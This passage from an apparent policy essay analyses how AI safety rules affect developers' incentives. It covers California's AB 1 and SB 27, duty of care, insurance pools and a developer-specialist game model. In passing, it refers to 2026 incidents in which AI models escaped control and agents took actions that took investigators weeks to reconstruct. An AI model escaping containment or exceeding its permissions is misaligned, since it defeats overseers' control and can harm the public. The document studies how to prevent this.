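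None of these motives supports the crowding-out explanation much. If the companies paused because they feared investigators, enforcement increased work on a risk that agencies can barely police, which is a welcome spillover. If Anthropic paused out of conviction, or to win recruits and influence a law, then $v_b$ was high enough to produce costly work even while states were suing over chatbots. Crowding out could still have shortened the pauses, but neither company's account shows any sign of that.

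Six weeks without pretraining adds to safety work only if people use the time to fix something. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to alignment and safety. The comment gives no figure, but such a move would directly increase safety work that no agency enforces, and it could outlast the delay.

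## Rules that could protect work no agency enforces

Anthropic could move its researchers back from alignment to improving its models next month, and no agency could object. In the two-risk model, a law can protect alignment work like this by raising its value to the firm ($v_b$), by making it compete less with policed work ($k$), or by setting its amount ($b$) directly. On 7 December 2026 California legislators introduced two bills, AB 1 and SB 27, that would mostly use the first and third methods. The legislature takes them up in January 2027, and their text may change.

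### Wider incident reporting

AB 1 would strengthen SB 53, California's existing law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office says in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) that the bill would make developers report loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to tell the state, instead of the 15 days SB 53 allows. If lives were at imminent risk, they would have one hour instead of 24.

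A manager who knows that the state will learn of an escaped model has more reason to prevent an escape, so $v_b$ should rise. But reporting alone may not achieve much. The Californian factories that Lee and Kaul studied had to report their toxic releases every year, and the releases still rose. AB 1 would add a consequence by letting the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a developer disclose information about one, so part of an unpoliced risk would become policed.

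A duty to report can also discourage a developer from looking for incidents. Suppose a monitoring system has a 10 percent chance each year of catching an escape that the developer would otherwise miss, and that reporting an escape costs $50 million in legal fees and lost business. The duty then adds $5 million a year to the expected cost of monitoring. If outsiders would eventually discover a fifth of the missed escapes, each discovery would have to cost the developer $250 million to offset that added cost. A law could therefore set a much higher penalty when a victim finds the incident first, as Hugging Face did in July.

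SB 53's summaries of internal-use risk have the same flaw, because they cover only the assessments a developer chooses to make. AB 1 would require developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. A developer could no longer avoid reporting by assessing nothing, though it could still pick tests it expected the model to pass.

The shorter deadline also has drawbacks. METR and Redwood needed more than a month to establish what OpenAI's agents had done, so a report after 24 hours would often contain little. The engineers best able to write it would also be trying to contain the model. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would take less of their time.

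### Evaluators inside the company

AB 1 would also place evaluators inside each developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. The state would assign them, so they would have less reason than a hired auditor to keep the developer happy.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes a plan to enrol AI auditors with a state agency and set minimum standards for their work. By mid-September 2026, Governor Newsom had signed bills on independent audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

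The best evidence for keeping evaluators on site comes from Zou's study of air monitors, in which the pollution gap between monitored and unmonitored days almost disappeared where monitors ran more often. A developer can prepare for a yearly audit much as a city prepares for a monitoring day, but would find this harder with an evaluator in the building.

An air monitor measures something definite, but nobody has an equivalent instrument for loss of control. BP's auditors visited its refineries and mainly checked that the required systems existed. An evaluator could still check simple, important facts, such as whether monitoring is switched on and whether a test can reach the internet. Those two checks might have caught the gap at OpenAI and the mistaken connection at Anthropic in 2026.

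California would also have to recruit the evaluators. If it placed five at each of six developers, it would need 30 people who understand frontier models, almost twice the 16 or so who, by Kokotajlo's estimate, were working on the safety of very advanced AI at OpenAI in 2024. If the state recruited them from safety teams, $b$ could fall at the companies it was trying to protect.

### Minimum spending on safety and security

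SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would give the state more direct control over how much safety work developers do. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes monthly public reports on how large developers divide their computing power among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. The Office of Emergency Services could require developers to devote a minimum share of their computing power to reducing risk, after making formal findings and considering less burdensome options.

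The bill would also allow limits on the computing power that developers use to improve their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, says the bill could seriously slow progress in AI and supports it for that reason. A developer could meet a minimum share by doing more safety work or by doing less of everything else.

OpenAI reportedly never gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, which shows why a legal minimum might help. With monthly verified reports, outsiders would have known about the shortfall within weeks, and a state with the powers in SB 27 could have ordered the company to provide the missing computing power.

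A developer could also meet a spending floor by relabelling work it already does. Suppose a company uses 3 percent of its computing power to study loss of control, 5 percent on filters that protect users, and 7 percent on training its chatbot to follow instructions. It counts the first two as safety work, for a total of 8 percent. If the state then requires 15 percent, the company can defensibly call the instruction training "alignment" and meet the requirement without running any new experiments.

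An independent evaluator can confirm that the training took place, but has to judge what it was for. A narrow legal definition would exclude the instruction training, but it might also exclude kinds of research that nobody had thought of when the state wrote the rule. A company short of ideas or researchers can also waste computing power by running the same test a thousand times to use up its quota.

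Even if the company labels its work honestly, a floor on total safety work can fail to prevent crowding out. In the earlier example with $k = 0.5$, an investigation raised total effort from 1.33 to 1.67 while halving the work on the unpoliced risk. A floor of 1.5 would have forced more work before the investigation, but the company would already be above it afterwards. A floor of 2 would still make the company raise $b$ from 0.33 to 0.5 and $a$ from 1.33 to 1.5, because when it has to add work, it adds some of each kind.

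A minimum for unenforced work alone would protect $b$ whatever happened to $v_a$ or $k$. To apply it, the state would need the monthly reports to separate work on loss of control from work on chatbots, and the three categories listed by Data Governance Signal don't. If the state divided the risk-reduction category in two, the reports would regularly measure unenforced work, which any test of crowding out needs. The divided reports might be worth having for that reason even if the state never set a minimum.

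### A general duty of care

A duty of care would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, whatever they promised in their published plans. US senators were discussing such a duty in September 2026. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking those steps. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

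A duty of care would raise $v_b$ without giving developers a reason to promise less. Under SB 53, a developer that never promises to monitor its internal tests breaks no promise by leaving them unmonitored, but under a duty of care it would have to explain why that was reasonable. Shavell's finding that a negligence rule makes the judgment-proof problem less severe also supports a duty of care.

A rule that requires "reasonable" precautions has a weakness, because courts often judge what is reasonable by what other companies do. If every developer neglects a precaution, each can cite the others' neglect in its defense. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both left some hacking tests unmonitored. The state could publish a list of minimum precautions, but developers might then take only the precautions on the list.

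The Senate plan described in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) includes a responsibility to design safe products. If the final duty covered only known risks, developers might avoid investigating in order to limit it. A duty that covered only products could also leave out models that the developer never sells.

Stan reports that the draft would override state AI laws. A federal duty with a well-staffed enforcer might still be worth giving up SB 53 for. But if the federal enforcer rarely asked for proof, the country would lose California's reports and gain very little. By December, Congress seemed unable to compromise, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

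### Liability and insurance

Greater liability raises $v_b$ by making a catastrophe cost the developer more. But damages above a company's worth can't add to its incentive, and victims still have to trace the harm to a defendant. Another bill introduced in California in December concerns developers' liability.

Insurance can help with some of the other causes of neglect. A premium is due this year even if the disaster is decades away, so it puts a distant loss into the current budget. It can also make up for a manager's doubts about the risk. A chief executive who thinks the chance of an accident is zero will still notice a $20 million premium from an insurer who thinks it is 1 percent.

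Insurance can also make a company careless. Suppose a developer faces a 1 percent annual chance of an accident that would cost it $2 billion, and a $5 million precaution would halve that chance. Without insurance, the precaution saves the developer $10 million a year on average, so it is worth buying. If the developer is fully insured at a fixed premium of $20 million, the insurer gets the saving and the developer has no reason to pay for the precaution. If the insurer lowers the premium to $10 million for companies that take the precaution, it is worth buying again.

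The insurer therefore has to know whether the developer takes the precaution and roughly how much it helps. Insurers learn how much a precaution helps from past claims, which exist for car crashes but not for a disaster that has never happened. Insurers would need engineers who can inspect internal models, and the developer would have to give them access.

The insurer also needs enough of its own money at risk. West Fertilizer's last insurer had sold it only $1 million of liability cover. A measure that cut the annual chance of an explosion by one percentage point would have saved the insurer at most $10,000 a year, so an expensive inspection made no financial sense for it. With well over $100 million in damage at stake, the same measure would have been worth more than $1 million a year to the town.

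Finally, the company must not be able to switch to a less demanding insurer, as West Fertilizer did. The nuclear utilities come closest to meeting all of these conditions, because they share an insurer and must all contribute after a large accident. AI developers could form a similar pool, and a legal requirement to join would stop the most careless company from staying out. Each member would then lose money when another had an accident, so rivals would have a reason to care about one another's internal tests.

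A pool would have the most influence over accidents it could pay for. If it held $100 billion, it would gain no more from preventing a $5 trillion catastrophe than from preventing a $100 billion one. Its members might also prefer to insure the frequent chatbot claims they already understand. That would raise $v_a$, so a mandate would have to specify cover for rare disasters.

### A weak rule on the wrong company

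Some rules apply to the developer of a general-purpose model, and others to the companies that build products on it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, uses a game between one developer and one such company, a "specialist", to show how a rule on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe.

The regulator moves first and announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The two companies then agree how to split the revenue. The developer brings the model to safety level $s_0$, and the specialist raises it to $s_1$. Either can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. If the developer's share of the revenue is $\delta$, their profits are

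$$\text{developer: } \delta r s_1 - c_0 s_0^2 \qquad \text{specialist: } (1-\delta) r s_1 - c_1 (s_1 - s_0)^2$$

Here $r$ is the revenue from each unit of final safety, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ set the cost of each company's work. Each company pays only for the safety it adds, and each unit costs more than the last.

The specialist moves last and, without a rule, adds $(1-\delta)r/2c_1$ no matter how much the developer has added. The developer knows this, so it expects each unit it adds to raise final safety by one unit and chooses $s_0 = \delta r/2c_0$. If $r$, $c_0$ and $c_1$ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each earns about 0.19.

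Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.4, which it already exceeds. If the developer does no safety work, the specialist has to do all 0.4 itself. It still makes a small profit of 0.04, so it stays in business. The developer earns half of 0.4, or 0.2, at no cost, which is slightly more than before. It therefore stops its safety work, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

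With an equal split, this happens for any floor between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by doing nothing. Above 0.5, the floor is higher than the original level of safety, so the product gets safer even though the developer does less.

| Rule | Developer's work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
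| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari prove that however the two companies share the revenue, some weak floor on the specialist lowers safety. The effect can be small. In their example, the floor is 0.49 and the companies renegotiate their split. The developer gets about 88 percent of the revenue and the specialist makes no profit, but final safety falls only from 0.5 to 0.49.

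Rules on both companies can make the product safer and both companies more profitable. In the last row of the table, final safety doubles and each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.19. An informal agreement couldn't achieve this. If the developer did its 0.5 of safety work first, the specialist would add only 0.25, raising its own profit to 0.31 and cutting the developer's to 0.13. The developer expects this, so it doesn't do the extra work. A legal minimum for the specialist prevents this, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

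This is a shift of work between firms. Safety is a single quantity in the game, so the result is not evidence that enforcing one rule makes a company neglect a different risk. The version closest to the two-risk model is a later one in which companies also invest in performance. When work on performance makes safety work cheaper (like a negative $k$), both companies exceed a floor that applies to both.

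*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, the paper that models competing travel agencies, finds instead that a rule on the agencies never reduces anyone's total safety and never causes the provider of the language model to do less. Suppose each agency wants safety training worth 100 units and the provider supplies 40, so the agency adds 60. A rule that requires a total of 90 changes nothing, but one that requires 120 makes the agency add more, unless the provider chooses to supply more itself.

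The two cases differ mainly in what the second company does without a rule. Laufer's specialist adds a fixed amount to whatever it receives, so a developer that cuts its own work gets a less safe product. A floor changes that by forcing the specialist to fill the gap. The travel agencies already fill the gap because they aim for a total of 100, so a floor gives the provider no new opportunity to cut its work. The companies behave differently because Laufer's specialist finds each extra unit harder to add but equally valuable, while an agency pays a constant price for data that becomes less valuable as it accumulates.

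The models also differ in when payment is agreed. The companies in Laufer's model agree on their shares before the developer starts work, so the developer gets no extra reward for making the specialist's work easier. The provider in the other model negotiates its fees after investing, and can charge for part of what it saves the agencies.

A modest safety requirement for the provider achieves little in the travel-agency model. If the provider has to supply 70 units of safety work instead of 40, each agency cuts its own work from 60 to 30 and the total stays at 100. Larger fines for accidents would raise the total because they make the agencies want more safety. The travel-agency model also assumes perfect enforcement, which is much more plausible for a chatbot that an inspector can test than for an AI system inside a company.

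For ordinary chatbot errors, the travel-agency model seems more realistic, since safety training has diminishing returns. Neither model covers internal use, where there is no second company to fill or exploit a gap, so a rule about internal use has to apply to the developer.

### The case against new rules

New rules could use up the time of the people they are meant to protect. Suppose a developer has 20 people working on loss of control, and new reports, assessments and meetings with evaluators take a fifth of their time. The developer would then need 25 people to do as much other work as before. If the rules led it to hire only three more, $b$ would fall even though the rules had raised $v_b$.

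Some experience supports this worry. Anthropic found that testing every three months led to rushed tests, and the Baker Panel thought that too many initiatives had overloaded BP's refinery staff. Both companies imposed these burdens on themselves, and a law would be harder to change.

But some of the required work is safety work. A good risk assessment may find a problem, and someone preparing for an evaluator may notice that a test is connected to the internet. If half the time spent on compliance also reduced the risk, the team would need to grow only from 20 to about 22. Lawyers and accountants could also write much of a monthly report on computing power.

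Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who supports SB 27, doubts that developers would otherwise use the time well. White quotes him as saying that companies are largely skipping basic safety practices because "nobody has the time" and none of them will risk falling behind. If Adler is right, paperwork would displace less safety work than the objection assumes. A rule that binds every developer also puts each of them at less of a disadvantage, because their rivals have to spend the time too.

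States could reduce the burden by accepting one another's documents. Even if AB 1 shortens California's reporting deadline to 24 hours, New York's will still be 72 hours. A common form and deadline would free some staff without weakening any duty.

New rules would also create more work that agencies police, which is a harder problem. If AB 1 passes, internal testing of today's models will be subject to evaluators, deadlines and emergency orders, while long-term research on controlling much more capable models, which needs many of the same people, will still have none of these. A developer might reasonably move its best alignment researchers to the work that the evaluators check. Of the remedies above, only a spending floor with a separate category for long-term research would protect that research directly.
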